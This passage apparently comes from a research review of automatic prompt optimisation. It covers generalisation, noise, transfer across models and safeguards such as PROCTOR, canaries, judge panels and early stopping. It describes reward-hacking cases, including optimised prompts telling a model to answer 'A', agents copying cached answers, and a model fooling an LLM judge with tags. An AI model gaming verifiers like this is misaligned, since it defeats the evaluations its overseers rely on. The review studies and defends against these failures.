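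Even a large gain on validation questions can become a loss on test questions. Giummarra and colleagues also ran SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of written advice for the task model. It raised Qwen's HotpotQA score by 15.6 points on the validation questions used for selection but lowered it by 3.2 points on the test questions. More often, gains seem to shrink but not disappear. Across 17 optimised prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the average gain was 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions.

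### Differences among prompts and noise among answers

Chance also makes it harder for a search to recognise a better prompt. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, split the variation in prompts' scores into a part due to real differences among prompts and a part due to randomness in the answers. Suppose N prompts each answer one question M times, and prompt n is right with probability pₙ. If p̄ is the average of these probabilities, then:

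expected variance of the scores = noise + signal

noise = (N − 1) / N² × the sum over prompts of pₙ(1 − pₙ) / M

signal = the average over prompts of (pₙ − p̄)²

If two prompts have success rates of 0.50 and 0.60 and each is scored on four answers, the noise is ¼ × (0.25 + 0.24) / 4, or about 0.031. The signal is 0.05², or 0.0025, so the noise is about 12 times as large. The better prompt scores higher only 48% of the time. The worse prompt scores higher 26% of the time, and the rest are ties.

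With 100 answers per prompt, the noise falls to 0.0012 while the signal stays at 0.0025, so the better prompt scores higher about 91% of the time.

### Why the search worked on IFBench and failed on AIME

Gao and colleagues trained a prompt writer by reinforcement learning, as in RLPE, but did not show it the task model's answers. The writer and the task model were both versions of Qwen3-4B. The writer trained on either 64 questions from IFBench's training data or the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with fixed rules for scoring.

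On IFBench's test questions, which had new constraints, the trained writer raised the pass rate from 35.0% to 39.5%, and GEPA reached 39.1%. On AIME 2025, the trained writer scored 47.2% and GEPA 46.9%, compared with 47.0% without optimisation.

Gao and colleagues generated 16 prompts for each task and collected 128 answers per question under each prompt. On IFBench, the differences between the prompts' true pass rates were much larger than the differences in score that chance would produce. On AIME, they were smaller. This is probably because a prompt can include an instruction to check the output against a list of constraints, but a short instruction can't supply the idea needed to solve a hard maths problem.

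Adding questions reduces noise, because the total number of answers grows, but it can also reduce the signal. Suppose prompt A solves one problem 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, and prompt B does the reverse. Either problem alone gives a signal of 0.04. Over both problems, each prompt scores 0.60, so the signal is zero.

As Gao and colleagues added AIME problems, the signal fell faster than the noise. On IFBench, the signal-to-noise ratio stayed about the same, because a prompt that helped with one question tended to help with others.

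A weak signal over many questions can be accurate. In the example, neither prompt is better overall, so a search that finds no difference between them is correct. Training on fewer questions is useful only if the advice that scores highest on them also helps elsewhere.

### Two problems that were enough

The p1 method searches for such questions. It estimates the signal for every small subset of the training problems and trains the prompt writer only on the subset with the strongest signal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on later maths competitions. HMMT is a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT.

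| Training problems from AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, November 2025 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no optimisation) | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| All 30 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| Numbers 1 and 23 | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |
| Numbers 17 and 27 | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| Number 25 alone | 45.0 | 51.3 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

The best prompt from problems 1 and 23 also improved a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. It is an instruction to write out all thinking, including doubts and dead ends, which could help with almost any problem. GEPA's prompt contained detailed facts about line segments of fixed length, apparently taken from a training problem. Those facts may be correct but useless on other problems, which is a failure to generalise that doesn't come from a verifier error.

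Problems 1 and 23 gave the best result of five subsets that Gao and colleagues report for this model, so luck may account for some of the 7-point gain on AIME 2025. Luck is less likely to explain why the same subset came first on three other competitions. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as the task model, the best pair gained only 1.4 points on AIME 2025. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it requires 61,440 answers before training starts (128 answers to each of 30 problems under each of 16 prompts).

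On IFBench, training on fewer questions led to a lower test score. Training on a single question raised the training reward by 0.38, compared with 0.15 for all 64, but the test score was 35.4%, almost the same as without optimisation.

### A strong signal from narrow constraints

The signal was clearest for constraints on the form of a reply, where the verifier leaves the most unchecked. This should worry anyone who relies on such a search, because the signal measures differences in pass rates, whatever causes them. In the invented bullet-point example, the starting prompt passed 70% of the time and the prompt asking for three empty bullets passed every time. The signal between them is 0.0225, nine times the signal between prompts with pass rates of 50% and 60%. Adding more questions with the same constraint would not weaken this signal, because empty bullets pass on all of them.

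A prompt search may work best on the tasks where its score is the poorest measure of answer quality. Gao and colleagues did not measure the quality of the IFBench replies, so their gain could include exploits as well as real improvements. A strong signal doesn't prove an exploit, because a model that overlooks a constraint may only need a reminder.

### A mistake in the starting prompt

A search can also fail because the optimiser model never proposes the right change. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, ran GEPA on GSM8K from what they describe as its official starting prompt. The prompt asks for a structured reply with the final answer before the working, so the model answers before it has done any reasoning. The task model was Qwen3-4B and the optimiser model Qwen3-8B.

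In their own method, VISTA, one model suggests causes for the failures, mostly from a list of common faults, and another rewrites the prompt to fix each suspected cause. VISTA keeps the rewrite that helps most. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in per cent.

| Starting prompt | No optimisation | GEPA | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before working | 23.81 | 13.50 | 87.57 |
| Order corrected by hand | 85.59 | 86.53 | 87.34 |
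| One plain sentence | 20.67 | 21.68 | 85.67 |

GEPA's revisions added instructions to work step by step, check calculations and explain the reasoning, but none of the revisions moved the answer to the end. This failure is not reward hacking either, because the verifier correctly rejected the answers.

The fall to 13.50% is less certain than GEPA's failure to improve, because GEPA finished at 23.43%, almost where it began, when GPT-4o mini was the optimiser model. If Liu and colleagues let GEPA choose its final prompt by validation score, as it normally does, the worse prompt must have scored at least as well as the starting prompt on validation.

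VISTA's success depends heavily on its list of faults, which Liu and colleagues wrote by hand. When the model had to suggest causes without the list, accuracy was 22.97%. Correcting the order by hand, without any search, gave 85.59%. VISTA is good evidence that the right hint can make a failing search succeed, but weaker evidence that it would find a fault not on the list.

GEPA can recover from some bad starting prompts. In *ESPO* (2026), which introduces a rival optimiser, GEPA started from deliberately weak prompts and raised the average score over seven datasets from 31.12% to 70.91%. One of these prompts told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. An optimiser can fairly easily trace wrong labels to such an instruction, but wrong sums give it no sign that the order of two fields is at fault.

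A prompt's faults can go unnoticed when the task model is stronger. Liu and colleagues optimised the faulty prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini with GEPA and with VISTA, then used both results with Qwen3-4B. GEPA's prompt scored 22.74% and VISTA's scored 86.05%.

### Moving to other models

Singhal and colleagues tested whether RLPE's trained prompt writer could help models it had not trained with. The writer trained on Enigmata read answers from each new model and wrote ten new prompts for it, so the test measured the writer's skill rather than how well old prompts transfer. The table shows the average change from the baseline prompt.

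| Task model | Change on Enigmata, in points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (used in training) | +16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 |

The skill carried over well to a model six times larger in the same family, but on average it harmed three of the four models from other families. Singhal and colleagues also point to the best of the ten prompts, which gained 8.5 points on GPT-5 nano and 2.8 on Gemma. They picked those prompts by their test scores, so luck inflates these gains, just as it inflates the top score among 20 equally good prompts.

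They then tested the trained writers on JustLogic, a set of logic problems that none had trained on, with gpt-oss-20b as the task model. The baseline prompt scored 0.484 and the untrained writer's prompts averaged 0.500. The three trained writers averaged between 0.530 and 0.544, so the gains from training on other tasks seem to transfer. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.596 without such training. GEPA, which could search on JustLogic itself, reached 0.655.

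Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) moved optimised prompts between models in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They ran six optimisers on eight task models, using 559 chess puzzles to search for prompts and another 559 to test them. A program compared each move with the puzzle's solution.

Four of the eight models improved with at least one optimiser. The largest gain was 7.6 points, on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, but some of the smaller gains may be due to chance because Lesort and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. No optimiser improved GPT-5.6 Luna, and one that added worked examples reduced its accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%.

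Giving one model's prompt to another raised accuracy in 31 of 49 cases and lowered it in 16. The prompt behind the largest gain lowered accuracy for five of the seven other models. The prompt that raised accuracy for all seven others came from Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, which can only choose from a list of legal moves.

They also had three of the improved models play short games against a chess engine. The engine's ratings of the models' moves showed no significant improvement. Every puzzle has a winning idea to find, but most positions in a game do not, so better puzzle scores do not necessarily mean better play. *TextReg* (2026) similarly distinguishes between new questions from the same source and related but different tasks, since a prompt can work well on new questions and still fail on a related task.

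### Stronger models

Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the gains from black-box prompt optimisation shrink as models grow. They tested Qwen 2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, DeepSeek V3 with 671 billion, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On SST-5, where models rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-level scale, the optimiser EvoPrompt improved accuracy by 12% for the smallest Qwen model, 5.9% for the largest and 1.1% for DeepSeek V3.

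These are relative improvements. For DeepSeek V3, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 56.6%, which is three more reviews classified correctly out of 500. The optimised prompts mostly replaced words with synonyms, so the result may reflect the optimisers as much as the models. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Other evidence on how model strength affects the gains is mixed. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, GEPA produced larger gains on GPT-4.1 Mini than on Qwen3 8B. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) lists earlier studies of hand-written prompts with similarly mixed results. In one, gains grew with model size, but in another, asking for step-by-step reasoning made a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models.

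Yang and Li (2026) tested newer reasoning models in *Compile as Hypothesis*. None of four kinds of optimiser, including GEPA, produced a significant gain on Qwen3.8-Flash. The model had little room to improve on some tasks. It already solved all 60 problems from two years of the AIME. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored about 87%, and GEPA found no revision worth keeping in 28 attempts.

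Yang and Li conclude that prompt search can fix misunderstandings about instructions and format, but can't supply missing knowledge or make up for a limit on answer length. This explanation fits the gains and failures on other tasks better than model size alone does. But many of their comparisons used only 20 test examples, so they could have missed modest gains.

Yang and Li's one large gain came from GEPA on GPT-6, where the score on a financial analysis task with fixed scoring rules rose from 0.704 to 0.844. GEPA's prompt included a style section that copied the scoring rules from the feedback and included a warning that violations lead to "scoring failure". Without that section, the score was 0.809. Yang and Li therefore attribute 0.035 of the gain to gaming and about 0.105 to better instructions, such as the order of the calculations.

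In this rare example, an ordinary search with a strict verifier and a recent model appears to have found both an exploit and an improvement. How much of the gain came from each is uncertain, because Yang and Li elsewhere give GEPA's score on this task as 0.891 without explaining the difference. The copied rules could also be useful to someone who wants that style of summary.

Most experiments on whether optimised prompts generalise, including the main tests of p1, VISTA and RLPE, have used small or older task models. Tests on models from 2026 showed clear gains on MATH-500 and some chess puzzles, but also many null results. The GPT-6 result covers only one task.

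## Tests and safeguards for an optimised prompt

An optimised prompt can combine an exploit with a real improvement, as GEPA's prompt for GPT-6 apparently did. Its score doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. Developers usually test such a prompt on new questions with the same verifier. They can also score its answers with an independent evaluator, which is a person, program or model that doesn't share the verifier's rule. Wahi points out that these two tests catch different problems.

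### New questions and independent evaluators

In *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) ran SkillOpt, which optimises written advice, on a set of multiple-choice maths questions called LiveMath. In round 16, SkillOpt accepted a prompt that told the model to answer "A" without reasoning. Accuracy rose sharply because "A" was the right answer unusually often.

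Suppose "A" is the right answer to 60% of such questions and an honest prompt gets 45% right. The "A" prompt scores about 0.60 on both the questions used in the search and new questions from the same source, so it passes the usual test. It scores 0 with an evaluator that also requires a sound argument for the answer.

A second program that only compared letters with the answer key would also give the prompt a score of 0.60, so an independent evaluator has to check something that the verifier does not check. Changing the questions can also work. With four options in random order, the prompt would score about 0.25.

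If a prompt contains worked solutions to the questions used in the search, an independent evaluator would approve the model's answers to those questions, so only testing on new questions would reveal the memorisation.

| Prompt | New questions, same verifier | Search questions, independent evaluator | New questions, independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions to the search questions | Low | High | Low |
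| "Answer A" without reasoning | High | Low | Low |
| A better method | High | High | High |

Most published gains were measured with the test in the first of these columns. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its optimiser was best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and software tested. On LiveMath, it raised GPT-5.5's score on held-out questions from 37.6% to 66.9%. The paper describes the resulting instructions as general procedures, which is evidence against a shortcut like "Answer A". But the held-out questions came from the same benchmark and had the same scorer, so the score alone can't rule out a shortcut.

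The difference between two prompts' scores also has to be larger than chance would produce. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How PROCTOR accepts a change

Wahi designed PROCTOR, a system for optimising prompts, in response to production failures such as agents copying cached answers. It divides the work among four roles, each played by a language model. Only the Orchestrator can run tests or change files. A typical round works like this:

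1. The Orchestrator runs the current prompt on the training cases.
2. The Critic reads the failures and diagnoses the cause, but may not write any prompt text.
3. The Optimizer drafts a small change, called a patch.
4. The Orchestrator runs mechanical checks. It rejects a patch that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits to the instructions, tells the model to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format. The limit rises to five edits if the Critic has called for a larger restructuring.
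5. The Teacher, an LLM judge, reads the patch and decides whether it is clear, workable and likely to help with other cases.
6. The Orchestrator applies the patch and runs the training cases again. It restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

The Optimizer gets up to three attempts to repair a rejected patch. For a patch p, the acceptance rule is:

apply p only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

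keep p only if R(new prompt) ≥ R(old prompt)

M is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The Teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection.

This rule's weakness is that R comes from the same evaluator the search optimises against. Wahi's prompt full of words the judge favours would meet the condition on R, and the mechanical checks don't test for such words, so only the Teacher could have stopped it.

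### Isolation, frozen cases and canaries

PROCTOR runs the agents it tests without file access, in a workspace cleared of old results, so they can't copy cached answers whatever the prompt tells them. Removing file access also caused four cases to time out, because one prompt still told the agent to read a reference file. An instruction to skip the file fixed two of these cases when placed after the original instruction. A more forceful version placed before it fixed all four.

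The Orchestrator also sets aside some cases at the start and never changes the split. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher receive only training cases, and the Orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate from the held-out cases. It raises a warning if the training score rises and the held-out score does not. However, the acceptance rule doesn't use the held-out score, and the same evaluator produces both scores. Wahi sets no cases aside in suites with fewer than 20 cases, and seven of the ten suites are that small.

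A canary is a test case with a deliberately wrong reference answer, so no honest run should pass it. The idea came from the contract case that mistakenly treated a full stop as a violation. If an agent passes a canary, it has probably seen the answer key, and the developer should investigate before trusting any of the scores.

Wahi warns that passing a canary does not prove cheating, since luck or a fault in the evaluator could also produce a pass, and says that canaries should not count towards the reported accuracy. Canaries work best where answers are hard to guess. In a multiple-choice test, the "Answer A" prompt would pass any canary whose false key was "A", even without access to the key. It would fail every other canary, so a developer who relied on canaries might miss the exploit.

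### What PROCTOR stopped and what it can miss

Wahi gives a reason for each of the 13 interventions in about 50 rounds of optimisation.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| The patch replaced a rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary | 1 |

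The Teacher approved all six patches that lowered the pass rate, including one that reduced it from 88.9% to 33.3%. The two rejections for too many examples seem to result from inconsistent rules in PROCTOR, whose Optimizer instructions allowed three examples per patch while its mechanical check allowed one. The file-reading patches and the canary are better evidence that the safeguards can block or expose an exploit.

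These figures can't show how many exploits got through. Wahi did not run the same searches without the safeguards and left PROCTOR's effect on performance to a companion paper.

Wahi acknowledges that these safeguards can still fail. The Teacher is itself an LLM judge, and it evaluates text written to get its approval. The Optimizer keeps the Teacher's objections between attempts, so a patch accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only be more likely to pass the Teacher's review. The check for file-reading instructions matches known phrases, so it can miss new ones.

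Some errors by the judge that scores the agents also cannot be fixed mechanically. In one contract, an agent correctly reported an illegal 36-month term, but the judge failed it for not reporting a stray semicolon instead.

The safeguards add little compute. In the one run with full records, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite used about 45 million.

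### Improving the judge

Wahi also tried to improve an LLM judge that rates code from 1 to 5. The table shows how often its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 54 code directories. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
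| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for subscriptions left open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric produced no clear progress. In round 6, Wahi changed only the order of the output, so that the judge wrote its reasons before its score. According to Wahi, a judge that scores first will then write reasons to justify the score.

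Exact matches rose by only three directories over the original prompt, or five over round 5, and each figure comes from a single run. The fall in average error is more convincing, because 0.57 is well below the range of the first five rounds.

The reference ratings are a further weakness, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories. Wahi tuned a model to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average, then used it to rate the other 39. For those 39, the table shows only how well one model agrees with another. The judge matched 80% of the human ratings on a 15-directory subset used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the reference ratings on the full set.

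Rewriting a judge's prompt can improve its agreement with human reviewers. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), revisions raised agreement from 0.37 to 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge then stayed fixed while an agent used its verdicts to optimise prompts. A judge that agrees well with humans before optimisation may agree less afterwards, because the optimised prompts may produce a kind of answer that was rare in the calibration set and that the judge overrates.

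### Panels of judges

Researchers have tested panels of judges in answer selection and in weight training, but Wahi treats their effect inside a prompt search as an open question. A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If J judges are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the panel is worth:

effective votes = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine LLM judges, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

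*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested panels of judges on answers from a small model, which wrote 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. At least one answer was right for 44 problems. Picking the answer with the highest average score from five judges found a right answer for 12 problems, compared with 9 for the best single judge. The panel improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It reduced the overrating of the chosen answers more clearly than it improved accuracy.

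Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone. If every judge overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as if confident answers were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as an answer key or a human expert, can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab cite similar limits in training model weights, where combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

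### Limits on length and edits

Several teams have used edit limits when searching over prompts or similar instructions, but mostly to improve accuracy. In tests with GPT-5.5, Yang and colleagues ran SkillOpt without an edit limit and with its default limit, which falls from four edits per step to two over the run.

| Benchmark | With the limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 87.1 | 84.6 |
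| SpreadsheetBench | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveMath | 61.3 | 57.3 |

The exact limit on edits seems to matter little, since a starting limit of 16 did about as well as one of four. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) allows two edits per problem and reports steadier progress as a result. *DUET* (2026) also limits edits, but it exempts the first update and can accept a revision with up to twice the allowed number of edits.

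None of these results shows that an edit limit prevents exploits. The closest evidence is that PrefPO-Minimal slightly reduced the share of prompts flagged for hacking. An exploit as short as "Answer A" would fit within any of these limits. A limit on length has the same weakness. The exploits generally remained when Biddulph and Carroll shortened prompts after a search.

### Early stopping

Prompt searches usually stop when the score stops rising. *MAPRO* (2025), for example, stops when no recent round has improved the score by more than a small amount, and PROCTOR stops after three rounds without improvement. Such rules save money but don't stop a search whose score is rising because of an exploit.

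Yin and colleagues tested a more careful rule with both SkillOpt and GEPA. After each round, it compares the new prompt with the current one on every validation question and scores the change as 1, 0 or −1. The rule then updates a running total, which measures the evidence that another round is no longer worth at least one percentage point:

new total = old total × (1 + λ × (0.01 − change)), applied once for each question

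The number λ sets how strongly each question counts. With λ at 0.4 and 200 questions whose results don't change, the total grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round. The search stops when the total reaches 20, which would take four such rounds. The rule also starts a fresh total every round, so that early gains don't delay the decision, and uses the totals to estimate when progress ended. It returns the prompt from just before that point.

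| Search, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Tokens saved | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt on SearchQA | 91.6% | 82.43% | 82.00% |
| GEPA on SearchQA | 73.8% | 82.43% | 82.36% |
| SkillOpt on GSM8K | 89.8% | 97.40% | 98.20% |
| GEPA on GSM8K | 65.5% | 97.20% | 97.20% |

On LiveMath, the rule stopped SkillOpt at round 8 and returned the version from round 1, so the search never reached the "Answer A" version. This was a single run in which the exploit happened to appear late. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not identify reward hacking. If "Answer A" had appeared in round 2, it would have counted as progress under the rule and might well have been the version returned.

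Evidence from training model weights suggests that the choice of measure matters more than the stopping rule. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on GSM8K with a small LLM judge as the reward. The judge's score rose sharply, but test accuracy peaked early, and the model began adding brackets and HTML tags that fooled the judge. Stopping when test accuracy peaked would have avoided much of the damage, but waiting for the judge's score to level off would not have.

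An unsuitable measure can also lead a developer to stop optimising at the wrong time. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), stopping DPO training at the lowest evaluation loss selected a worse model than the one whose answers won the most comparisons. A developer who uses an independent measure to decide when to stop should keep a separate set of questions for the final test, because the search will have adapted to that measure.

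### A fair comparison with weight training

Developers could choose between these safeguards more easily if they knew whether prompt search exploits a verifier less than weight training does. Biddulph and Carroll came closest to testing this. They used both methods on the same tasks with the same proxy rewards, and measured the true reward separately. But the two methods had very different budgets, only one of the three environments had a strict verifier, and most of the GEPA runs included instructions to look for exploits.

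A controlled experiment comparing prompt search with training would start both methods from the same model and prompt, and give them the same training questions, strict verifier and total budget. The budget would include the optimiser model's usage. The prompt search would use ordinary instructions that don't mention exploits. At regular intervals, the researchers would score both methods on new questions, using an independent measure that never influenced the search, the training or the decision to stop. They would run each method several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

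Arunkumar and colleagues' task, which involves explaining access decisions, would be a good place to start because it has both an exact measure of the true reward and a verifier with a known flaw. Also running both methods with the exact measure as the verifier would show how much of any loss came from the flaw.

The researchers should compare the methods both at the same budget and at the same proxy reward. At the same budget, prompt search might look safer only because it raised the proxy reward less. If prompt search also had a higher true reward when the proxy rewards were equal, that would be much better evidence that leaving the weights fixed protects against reward hacking.
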